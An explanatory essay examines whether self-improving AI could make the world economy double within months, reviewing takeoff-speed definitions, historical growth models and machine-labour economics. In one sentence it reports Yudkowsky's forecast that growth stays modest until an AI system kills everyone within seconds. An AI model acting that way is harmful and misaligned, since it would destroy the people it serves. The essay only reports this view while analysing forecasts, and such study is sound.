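# Could self-improving AI double the economy within months?

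## What it would mean for the economy to double within months

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has recently grown by about 3% a year, a pace that doubles it roughly once in a generation. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that once machines outperform people at most cognitive work and can help to build better machines, world output might double in months, or even weeks. Others who take the technology just as seriously expect a doubling over one year or several, or growth much like today's.

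### The arithmetic of doubling

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises over a period, usually a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if that rate holds. At a yearly growth rate *g*, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A quantity that doubles every *m* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*m*) in a year.

| Growth in a year | Doubling time | Output after one year (start = 1) |
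|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.03 |
| 19% | 4 years | 1.19 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 year | 2 |
| 1,500% | 3 months | 16 |
| 409,500% | 1 month | 4,096 |
| about 450 quadrillion % | 1 week | about 4.5 quadrillion |

"Explosive growth" usually means growth in world output of more than 30% a year, which is ten times the present rate. Doubling every three months would mean growth of 1,500% a year, fifty times faster still. An argument that growth could reach 30% is therefore not enough to show that the economy could double within months, and that claim needs separate support.

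The economy could not double every week for a year. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If energy use rose in step with economic output, fifty-two weekly doublings would raise it to more than two hundred times the Sun's total power output. Even very large gains in efficiency would not close that gap, so a forecast of weekly doubling can only describe a short burst. A forecast of doubling within months is less constrained, but it is still ambiguous unless it specifies how long the pace lasts. People often use "output doubles within three months" to mean either a single doubling, after which growth slows and the world is twice as rich, or a pace that holds for a year and leaves the world sixteen times as rich.

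### Capability and output

Another, more serious ambiguity is between a rapid rise in AI capability, meaning what AI systems can do, and a rapid rise in economic output. People often treat arguments for the first as arguments for the second.

The capability claim goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some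 quotations of the passage leave out this proviso, but *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) gives it in full.

In that passage Good did not say how fast the explosion would be or make any claim about economic output. He also left unstated a quantitative step that the philosopher David Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis, which holds that within a certain class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If each generation adds much less than the one before, machines can keep improving and still gain very little in total.

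The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the fourth chapter of Bostrom's book, which asks how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called this transition the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He expected the pace to pick up after "crossover", the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. On his scale, a transition within months is only moderate. Later writers often use "fast takeoff" more loosely, for any transition to very powerful AI that takes months or less, and that sense is more useful for a question about months.

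The scale measures intelligence throughout. Bostrom did report the economist Robin Hanson's extrapolation to a world economy that doubles every two weeks, but he chose not to base the case for machine superintelligence on any growth curve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished the thesis of an intelligence explosion from that of a general economic or technological speed-up in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His example was Hanson's model of an economy in which computers can run software copies of human brains, so owners of capital can freely turn it into skilled labour. That economy doubles on the order of months, although no agent in it is smarter than existing humans or builds anything smarter. Very fast growth could therefore come from greatly increasing the number of human-level minds.

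Three scenarios in the same paper also illustrate the separation in the other direction. In the "intelligence fizzle", engineers build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but no easy discoveries remain and human workers are still cheaper, so life continues mostly as before. In the "intelligence combustion", AI takes over a growing share of the world's cognitive work and economic growth gradually speeds up until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. In the "intelligence explosion", one system rewrites its own software or acquires more of the hardware that already exists, becoming vastly more capable before anyone has to build a new chip factory. Yudkowsky presented these as points on a spectrum. Only the combustion scenario includes a doubling time for the economy, and it involves the least dramatic change in capability at any given moment.

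Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one, which in economic terms means raising the growth rate about tenfold. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but the impact could still be slow if regulation or safety concerns keep capable systems out of use and ease over decades. Scarce physical equipment could also limit output. Davidson says that going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AI systems might raise output by much less than a factor of two. Impact takeoff could also be faster than capabilities takeoff, if businesses adopt more advanced systems with less delay than earlier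 ones. He thinks impact is probably the more important question, but harder to forecast because more things influence it.

In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long AI would take to get from the human range to beyond the greatest human geniuses. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four years and 75% that it takes less than ten. His median for the spread of human-range AI through society is longer than four years. So in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman systems exist before the economy has finished absorbing human-level ones. Even if these estimates are right, they give no reason to expect output to double within months of the capability leap.

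### Christiano's test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world output to judge whether a transition is abrupt. He defined takeoff as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise the one-year doubling could by itself satisfy the test.

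The four-year doubling requires growth averaging 19% a year, far above any rate recorded for the world economy. Christiano's test measures how much warning people would get from growth figures, so an economy that doubled over four years, then over one year, then over three months would count as a slow takeoff even though it ended up doubling within months.

The *Takeoff speeds report* restates the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles over 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In 2017, Christiano guessed that the ratio would stay at about 2. Davidson's best guess is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by several slightly below 2, though he puts the chance of at least one ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

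By this standard, abrupt accelerations are rare. In the historical series that Davidson uses, the doublings that ended between 1500 and 1913 had ratios of between 2 and 3, and all five since then had ratios below 2. Daniel Kokotajlo, working for the research group AI Impacts, searched a longer series for every case in which output doubled in some number of years without having doubled before in four times as many, and found two. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when farming began, most likely without having doubled before in 24,000 years or less. It doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Estimates of world output for those millennia are sparse, so these precedents are weak, but they are enough that calling a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense "unprecedented" would be too strong.

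He later worked through an example in a reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. It assumes that machines substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, while AI output triples every year, going from 1.2 to 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output therefore goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. It doubles within a year only in the last step. In the four years before that, it rises from 101 to 200, which is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff just barely counts as slow.

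If AI output quadruples each year instead, the answer is the opposite. The total first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 50 to 200, and over the previous four years the total has risen by only about half. So in this simple model, the answer depends on whether AI output triples or quadruples each year. The model also supports the complaint in the post Christiano was replying to, that AI can grow at a steady rate for years with little effect on total output and then dominate it almost at once.

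He accordingly raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% in the original essay to 40–50% in the reply. Almost all of that probability now lay close to the boundary with slow takeoff, in cases like the fourfold one, and his probability of a truly abrupt jump had fallen below 10%, so he had conceded little to people who expect a sudden leap. He thought the biggest uncertainty was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If it earned tens of trillions of dollars, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

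Yudkowsky rejects the terms of the test. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he responded to the essay's description of the opposing view, in which annual growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% (a doubling about every ten weeks) without stopping at 30%. He instead expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI system killed everyone within seconds. His forecast is an extreme case of AI becoming highly capable without causing an economic boom.

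### The argument as a chain

The case for an economy that doubles within months, in the version that relies on self-improving AI, has five premises.

1. AI systems match or exceed people at most cognitive work.
2. Their owners can copy them cheaply, so the supply of cognitive labour no longer depends on the number of people.
3. They speed up AI research, which brings better systems sooner.
4. More and better AI raises output across the whole economy.
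5. Physical production, from power stations to factories and robots, keeps pace.

The *Takeoff speeds report* counts as "cognitive work" any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, that includes working out what is wrong with the pipes and deciding each hand movement, but not making the movements. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, which makes "most cognitive work" measurable.

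He also gives a rough figure for what "cheaply" might mean. A chip that rents for $1 an hour performs about 10^14 operations a second, and a common estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so ten chips, at $10 an hour in total, would match the brain's computation. The figure assumes that an AI system needs about as much computation as a brain does, and it doesn't address whether enough chips exist to replace a whole workforce.

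Good's argument uses only the premises about cognitive work and AI research. Hanson's model requires cheap copies and an economy able to use them, but it has no feedback from AI into AI research. So a doubling within months does not strictly require self-improvement. Self-improvement adds speed and a reason to think that machines would not stop at the human level.

How much faster growth in one link speeds up the next depends on the elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If the elasticity of output with respect to cognitive labour is 0.5, then 1% more cognitive labour yields 0.5% more output, with everything else held fixed. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, doubling the labour multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and doubling output takes four times the labour. Cognitive labour that doubles every month would therefore double output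 every two months. At an elasticity of 0.1, it would double output every ten months.

Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose a 1% rise in AI research effort raises the effective supply of cognitive labour by 0.5%, and each 1% rise in that labour raises output by 0.5%. The combined elasticity is 0.25, so research effort has to double about every three weeks for output to double every three months. An elasticity can also fall as AI labour becomes plentiful and the land, machinery or human labour used alongside it does not. Research effort could then double within months while output takes years to double.

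## The argument from past jumps in growth

World growth has sped up enormously at least twice, when farming began and again with the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson argues from those jumps that a third could cut the economy's doubling time to weeks or months. He estimates the size of the next jump from the earlier ones, so his argument doesn't depend on any of the five premises about AI. It assumes instead that the history is right and that two events are a fair guide to a third.

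### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson divides history into growth modes, periods in which output doubled at a roughly constant pace. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he begins with hunting and gathering. Over about two million years, the human population rose from some 10,000 to about 4 million. That is between eight and nine doublings, so each took roughly a quarter of a million years. Population can stand in for output because most people lived near subsistence, and extra output mostly fed extra people. After farming began, about 10,000 years ago, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Within the past few centuries, growth sped up again by a factor of 60, with output doubling about every 15 years.

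If the next jump is of similar size, growth will speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. Hanson concluded that the economy would then double in "a week to a month". But dividing his starting doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months. Today's economy also grows more slowly than that starting point, doubling about every 23 years.

| Doubling time before the jump | After a 60-fold jump | After a 250-fold jump |
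|---|---|---|
| 15 years (Hanson's figure in 2008) | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | nearly 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 6.3 years (from Hanson's earlier paper) | 5½ weeks | 9 days |

The last row may explain the discrepancy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) gave modern industry an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, and starting from there yields roughly the range Hanson published in his 2008 article. He didn't mention the 6.3-year figure in that article. The corrected range is still months at most.

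He expected the change to be abrupt because both earlier transitions took less time than output had previously needed to double. The transition to farming took a few millennia, while output had been doubling every quarter of a million years. The transition to industry took a few centuries, while output had been doubling every 900 years. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Two years later, it might have grown a million-fold. The earlier paper describes a hypothetical case in which output eventually doubles every 2.3 weeks. In 2041, the new mode raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. That would take 3% growth to about 3.2%, which would look like an ordinary good year. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger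 factor than in the previous two million years.

To estimate when this might happen, Hanson counted doublings. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and gathering and seven times under farming. By 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, so by this measure a transition was already overdue. He got a later date from the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about sixteen times before humans appeared. About sixteen doublings under industry would put the next transition around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would last until almost 2100, so this figure also seems to assume faster growth than the article describes. The methods in his earlier paper give dates from 1963 to 2162, a range too wide to be much use.

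By the same count, the new period might last seven to ten doublings. At three weeks to three months each, these would take between about five months and two and a half years and leave output 128 to 1,024 times larger. Hanson noted that even a mode with a two-year doubling time would be over in 40 years if it lasted twenty doublings. He thought growth would very likely run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the transition.

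He suggests that the cause could be machines that can do most human mental work. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and no improvement confined to one small sector could speed up the whole economy so much. But he derives the 60-fold and 250-fold figures from the history alone, so they don't depend on which cause he proposes.

### How much depends on the curve

Hanson's paper fits the history in two ways, which give different speeds for the next mode. The simpler fit treats world output as a sum of exponentials, in which several parts of the economy each grow at a constant rate from the beginning. A part that starts tiny but grows faster eventually makes up most of the total. A curve with three parts fits badly because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual. Hanson therefore added a fourth part, which doubles every 58 years, between farming (860 years) and industry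 (15 years).

This splits the 60-fold jump into two jumps of about 15-fold and about 4-fold. If the next jump resembles the larger of these, output will double every year, and if it resembles the smaller, every four years. Using each past jump as a model for the next gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

Hanson preferred a version with three modes and a formula that allows each transition to be sharp or gradual. Farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for the same land and labour, while industry replaced farming slowly because the two helped each other. In this version, every jump is between about 150-fold and 240-fold, and the predicted doubling times range from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this "remarkably precise". But one of the three jumps is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, and brain size isn't a measure of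 output.

This version has also forecast growth poorly. It has industry's contribution overtaking that of the older economy in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.7% a year, and still rising. The world economy has instead been growing at about 3%. Hanson ran a similar check, using only data up to 1900 to predict the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials, which allows for a next doubling time of years, forecast better than the version he preferred. It gave a 35-fold rise in output, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version gave only 22-fold.

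Hanson's estimate of the economy's next doubling time fell as he revised the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message he sent to a mailing list in June 1998, put it between one month and four years. The final version of the paper, Hanson (2000), gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years", though he wrote that the history only "weakly suggests" it.

Two jumps would be too few to predict the size of the next one even if nobody doubted the data. If speed-ups are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are equally far from no change, then past speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold imply a 50% chance that the next is between about 36-fold and 420-fold. An economy that had been doubling every 15 years would then double in somewhere between two weeks and five months. A range with a 90% chance of containing the next value is far wider,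 running from a doubling every 300 years to one every 26 minutes. Both ranges also depend on the assumption that there will be another jump.

### Smooth acceleration

Other researchers see a single process of acceleration in the same history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot pointed out that the human population had tended to grow faster the larger it was. The curve they fitted reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year, and the paper has become a well-known warning against taking such curves literally.

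The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for this pattern in 1993. A larger population comes up with more ideas, and each idea benefits more people because everyone can use it at once, whereas a physical object such as a plough can serve only one farmer at a time. Suppose the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, and suppose better technology lets the population grow until income per person is back at subsistence. Population then rises in step with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long.

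A more general form of this relationship is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is output, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If *B* is above zero, growth is hyperbolic: each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer's simple case has *B* equal to 1.

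In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted an equation of this kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks, such as epidemics, whose effects carry forward into later growth. His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. He recognises that infinite output is physically impossible, and suggests reading the result as a sign that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or may collapse if growth destroys a resource it depends on.

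When *B* is 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Leaving out the random shocks, an economy that doubles in 20 years would double again in 13.7 years, then in 9.3, 6.4 and 4.4. All the doubling times add up to 20 / (1 − 0.683), or about 63 years, so the economy would double infinitely many times within that period.

The hyperbolic reading therefore predicts acceleration but no particular new doubling time. Growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it, and the fastest pace it reaches depends on when that happens. In this example, output has to grow about 4,000-fold before it first doubles in less than three months, on the thirteenth doubling. If physical limits held the total increase to a hundredfold, output would still be taking about two years to double when growth stopped. The acceleration would also be gradual by the standard in Davidson's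 *Takeoff speeds report*, since each doubling takes only about 1.5 times as long as the next.

It is unclear whether the Industrial Revolution fits a smooth curve. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* plots doubling time against output and finds that the Industrial Revolution lies almost perfectly on the earlier trend, but it describes this analysis as very crude. Roodman's more careful test gave less support to a smooth curve. When he fitted his model to data ending in 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820.

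### Guesses about the distant past

Both readings rely on figures that nobody measured. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman multiplied rough population estimates by a fixed subsistence income of $400 a person. The economic historian Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, inferred early incomes from how fast the population seemed to be growing. Neither series contains much information about output beyond what the population estimates already imply.

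The population estimates are very uncertain. A database that Roodman drew on gives margins of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Errors that large can substantially change the growth rates calculated from the estimates. For example, if the estimates show the population tripling between AD 1 and 1500, they imply a doubling time of about 950 years. But if the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher than estimated, the population only doubled over that period, so the doubling time was 1,500 years.

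Hanson's figures for the foraging period are even less reliable. He took his estimate of half a million people living between one million and 500,000 BC from an older study. Roodman found that the area and population density in that study multiply to 9.65 million, and its author readily assumed there was a mistake when Roodman wrote to him or her. The results also depend on the start date. If the growth from 10,000 people to 4 million began only 200,000 years ago, the foraging population doubled about every 23,000 years, and farming made growth 25 times faster instead of 250 times.

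Ben Garfinkel made the fullest case against the view that growth accelerated smoothly in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined population estimates that archaeologists derive from radiocarbon dates. The better-grounded datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. When he fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, his range for *B* was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the data could not rule out exponential growth before industrialization.

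Garfinkel considers it at least as plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade raised English wages while coal was cheap, which made it worth inventing labour-saving machines. In his account, the habit of invention then sustained itself. Kremer's theory leaves out such circumstances. Garfinkel remarked that, taken to an extreme, it implies that hunter-gatherers as numerous as today's population would soon have been innovating faster than we do.

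Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year test of takeoff speed, accepted the complaint about the data but said it barely changed his view. He argued that if the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are worthless, they aren't evidence for or against smooth acceleration. The remaining data show slow growth in the distant past and clear acceleration after 1500, when the records are better. A model with separate jumps needs more adjustable parameters, and in his view it still fits the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel replied that a messy transition lasting a few centuries would not follow any tidy curve, and that the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize had distorted growth in that period anyway. The well-recorded centuries can't settle the dispute because both sides expect growth to have accelerated then.

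Roodman objected that much of the critique targets the value *B* = 1, when any value above zero produces runaway growth. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. But he pointed out that sceptics gain little by switching to Hanson's picture. Extrapolating it one step gives an economy that doubles in days or weeks. The revolution after that could arrive within days and bring a doubling time of seconds.

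He also complained that the sum of exponentials has no theory behind it. Taken literally, it means that the seeds of every later revolution were already growing two million years ago, and it does not explain how the state of an economy leads to the next growth mode.

### Two centuries of steady growth

The best-measured part of the record shows hardly any acceleration. In the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. If growth were simply hyperbolic, it should have become much faster over that time, because the country's economy and the world's population of inventors have grown enormously. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson himself saw little sign of recent acceleration in the figures for 1950 to 2003.

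Roodman argues that the steadiness of growth is the real puzzle. In his theoretical model, society reinvests part of its output in every input, including machinery, population, skills and technology. Such an economy almost never grows at a constant rate. It tends either to decline or to accelerate without limit, even if new ideas become harder to find at the pace recent American data suggest. Economists usually obtain steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Population is the natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without an obvious effect on economic growth per person.

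That is a fair criticism of standard theory, but it doesn't show that growth will accelerate again. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, offers a more specific explanation of what changed. For most of history, more ideas meant more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 this loop broke because richer societies began to have fewer children. Output could still rise, but it no longer made the number of people having ideas grow faster. If this is right, the long acceleration is compatible with the steady growth since then, and extending the old curve past 1880 is a mistake unless something restores the loop.

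Even constant growth may be too optimistic a default. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital don't account for. They found strong evidence across countries and periods that it rises by similar absolute amounts instead of similar percentages. An index that rises by two points a year grows by 2% at 100 but by only 1% at 200. If productivity follows that pattern, its growth rate falls unless the increases get larger.

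### What history supports without a mechanism

The historical record is a reason not to assume that growth must stay around 3%. Someone who had only seen the farming era would have had no reason to expect the economy to start doubling every 15 years. One version of the argument in Davidson's report relies on this record alone. It holds that explosive growth deserves some probability because growth has sped up greatly over the long run and nobody fully understands why. Garfinkel had doubts about the data, but thought that with nothing else to go on, two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. However, he did not say by when it would happen or how large it would be. Christiano summed up the case from historical extrapolation for an acceleration soon as "maybe, maybe not".

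The history gives little support to the much more specific claim that the economy could double within months. That forecast follows only if one counts the Industrial Revolution as a single jump, trusts the prehistoric figures, and assumes the ratio between growth rates carries over from one transition to the next. Hanson's own better-forecasting curve allows doubling times of one and four years as readily as a few weeks. To narrow that range, one has to know what would drive the next acceleration. Davidson's account suggests looking for a way to turn output into more workers and more ideas without waiting for children to grow up.

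## Growth when machines can replace workers

If machines could do workers' jobs, the economy could use its output to add workers by building more machines. It could then grow several times faster, even if AI never helped to improve AI. How much faster depends mainly on how soon each machine earns back what it cost.

### Why more machines are not enough today

In standard growth models, society saves part of its output and turns it into capital, such as machinery, buildings and computers. The workforce grows slowly, so as capital piles up, each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the last one did. Economists often write this as

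*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. If *α* is one-third, doubling the capital with the same workforce raises output by only 26%, so the average machine produces 37% less than before. Machines also wear out, and eventually replacing them takes everything that society invests. From then on, output grows only as fast as the workforce and technology allow.

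*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what economic theory implies if machines could do essentially all work. It starts from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When this elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output. Current estimates are no higher than 1, and labour is the scarce input.

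If machines can do workers' jobs, total output is what machines produce plus what people produce. New machines no longer need people to run them, and each one adds as much output as the first.

### Payback time

Suppose an economy has *N* such machines. Society invests a share of what they produce in a year, and that sum divided by the cost of a machine gives the number of new ones. Meanwhile some of the old ones wear out. Dividing the net increase by *N* gives

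growth rate = share of output invested × (yearly output of a machine ÷ its cost) − depreciation,

where depreciation is the share of machines that wears out each year, and a machine's output is net of the energy and materials it uses. *N* doesn't appear in the result, so growth doesn't slow down as the machines multiply.

A hypothetical machine costs $60,000 and adds $60,000 of output a year. If society invests 20% of output and 10% of the machines wear out each year, output grows by 0.2 × 1 − 0.1, or 10% a year. At that rate, about three times today's, output doubles roughly every seven years.

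Doubling every three months requires a continuous growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 0.25, or about 2.8 a year, which compounds to the sixteenfold yearly increase in the earlier table. Even if half of output is invested, the machine has to repay its cost in about two months.

| Output doubles every | Payback time needed if society invests 20% | Payback time needed if society invests 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 6½ months | 16½ months |
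| 1 year | 3 months | 7½ months |
| 3 months | 25 days | 2 months |
| 1 month | 9 days | 3 weeks |

Even if people reinvested all output, the economy could double every three months only if machines paid back their cost in about four months. A machine that replaces a worker but costs several years of that worker's output can therefore remove the limit that the supply of workers puts on growth, but the economy would still grow far more slowly than that.

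Trammell and Korinek describe the ratio of a machine's output to its cost as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If technology keeps raising that number, growth accelerates. They find that automating production alone would raise growth sharply under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not. They also point out that full automation doesn't require a sudden advance in AI. If machines that do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. But in that case the first machines would barely pay for themselves, so growth would accelerate from close to its old rate.

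Rapid growth may only require that machines can build more machines without human labour, even if people are still needed to make consumer goods. Suppose a 1% increase in machines raises the output of consumer goods by a third of a percent. If the number of machines doubles every three months, consumption doubles every nine months. If machines are poorer substitutes for people than this example assumes, the shortage of people holds consumption back much more.

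Work by one of the two economists found little evidence that machines building machines were driving growth in the supply chains for robots and computers up to 2025.

### Hanson's two papers of 1998

Hanson's 1998 model of machine labour produced doubling times of months, shortly after he had doubted that any single invention could have such an effect. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) explained the doubt by distinguishing two modes of growth. In the slow mode, people's impatience determines the growth rate. They will fund almost any project that pays a little more than they require for waiting, so better technology mostly leads them to invest more and hardly changes the rate of return. In the fast mode, they already invest nearly as much as they can, so the world's wealth is the limit, and better technology can raise returns and growth directly.

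He estimated that saving had risen from 13% of its upper limit in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and would reach that limit in about 2150 if the trend continued. He inferred these percentages from growth rates and called the 1750 figure very crude.

A technology would bring the fast mode forward only if it raised the return on the worst project that anyone still funds. Making a few projects very profitable achieves little, because investors race to be first and start each one as soon as it promises an ordinary return. Other inputs also limit the gains. Hanson wrote that even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little in the short term, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it. He listed land, raw materials, specialised labour, waste disposal and regulatory approval as other possible bottlenecks.

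Machines that can do any job come closer to meeting his condition than most inventions would, because nearly every project uses labour. In September 1998, Hanson wrote in a mailing-list post, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, that he had modelled such machines. The full paper is *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which economists usually cite as 2001.

In its simplest version, output depends on labour, computers and all other capital, including people's skills. Their exponents are *α* = 0.25 for labour, *γ* = 0.02 for computers and *β* = 0.5 for the rest. General technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. At first, computers are too expensive to replace people, and output grows by 4.3% a year. Once they are cheap enough, labour becomes something that investors can buy, and the steady growth rate is

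(*t* + (*α* + *γ*) × *c*) ÷ (1 − *α* − *β* − *γ*),

where *t* is the growth rate of general technology and *c* is the rate at which computers get cheaper, about 0.35 a year. This comes to 0.104 ÷ 0.23, or 45%, and output doubles every 18 months.

The doubling time of months comes from a second set of numbers, in which all three exponents are 20% higher and general technology improves more slowly, so that growth before the transition stays the same. Output then doubles in less than six months because the denominator, which measures how strongly returns diminish when all the inputs grow together, shrinks from 0.23 to 0.076. Doubling every input raises output by 71% with the first set of exponents and by 90% with the second. This modest change in a quantity that is hard to measure shortens the doubling time from a year and a half to a few months. If the exponents add up to 1, the denominator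 is zero and growth accelerates without settling at any rate.

The fast growth in this model also depends on computers continuing to get cheaper, whether through the work of AI or of people. If their price stopped falling, the formula would give 0.01 ÷ 0.23, which is again about 4.3%.

Hanson called his estimates conservative because he assumed substantial diminishing returns and no speed-up in technical progress. But he also made assumptions that favour faster growth. In his model, nothing wears out, all capital is ready for use as soon as someone orders it, and computer prices fall on schedule however many computers the economy buys. When he reserved a fifth of labour's original role for humans, the doubling time rose from 18 to 27 months. In a version where machines take over jobs one type at a time, their share of job types could rise from a quarter to three-quarters in about four years,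 so the economy would have some time to adjust even in a model without construction delays.

### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tried to put a price on the same idea. Their model has no technical progress at all. Output depends on labour, with an exponent of 0.7, and on capital, with an exponent of 0.3. Investors can buy either ordinary capital or AI systems that each do the work of one person. They took the remaining constant from the US economy in 2019, which produced about $20 trillion with 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. Ignoring depreciation, growth exceeds 30% a year if

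cost of an AI worker ≤ (share of output invested)^(10/7) × $150,000.

With 20% of output invested, the limit is about $15,000. They thought enough chips to match the human brain, commonly estimated at 10^15 operations a second, would cost roughly that much. So explosive growth looked possible at 2023 hardware prices if AI software could use the chips as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons.

In the paper's equations, the threshold is a price investors pay once for each AI worker they add, and depreciation determines how soon they have to pay it again. Pethokoukis (2023), in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*, instead reported it as $15,000 a year, and the paper itself sometimes refers to the cost of "running" an AI worker.

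In the model's long run, each AI worker has about $6,400 of other equipment, so adding one costs about $21,400 in total. The worker then produces about $32,400 a year, enough to repay the investment in eight months. At that rate of return, investing 20% of output yields growth of 30% a year. The US economy in 2019 had nearly $390,000 of capital per worker. The result therefore assumes that a relationship estimated for well-equipped people still holds for workers with about a sixtieth as much equipment. That may be reasonable for software or accounting, but it is hard to believe for mining or construction.

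This problem is worse for a doubling every three months than for 30% growth. Under the same equation, an AI worker would have to cost about $2,300 if society invests half of its output, or $630 if it invests a fifth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a pace at which the price of computer hardware per unit of performance halves every two and a half years, which would make chips that cheap in roughly seven to eleven years. But even at $2,300, each AI worker would have only about $1,000 of buildings, vehicles and tools to work with. In this model, cheap computation can double the economy within months only because output needs so little of anything else.

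The 30% figure is also sensitive to several costs:

- If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is towards the high end of the estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000. Society would then have to invest all of its output to reach 30% growth.
- The estimate leaves out robots. A spot-welding robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7% before depreciation, with a fifth of output invested.
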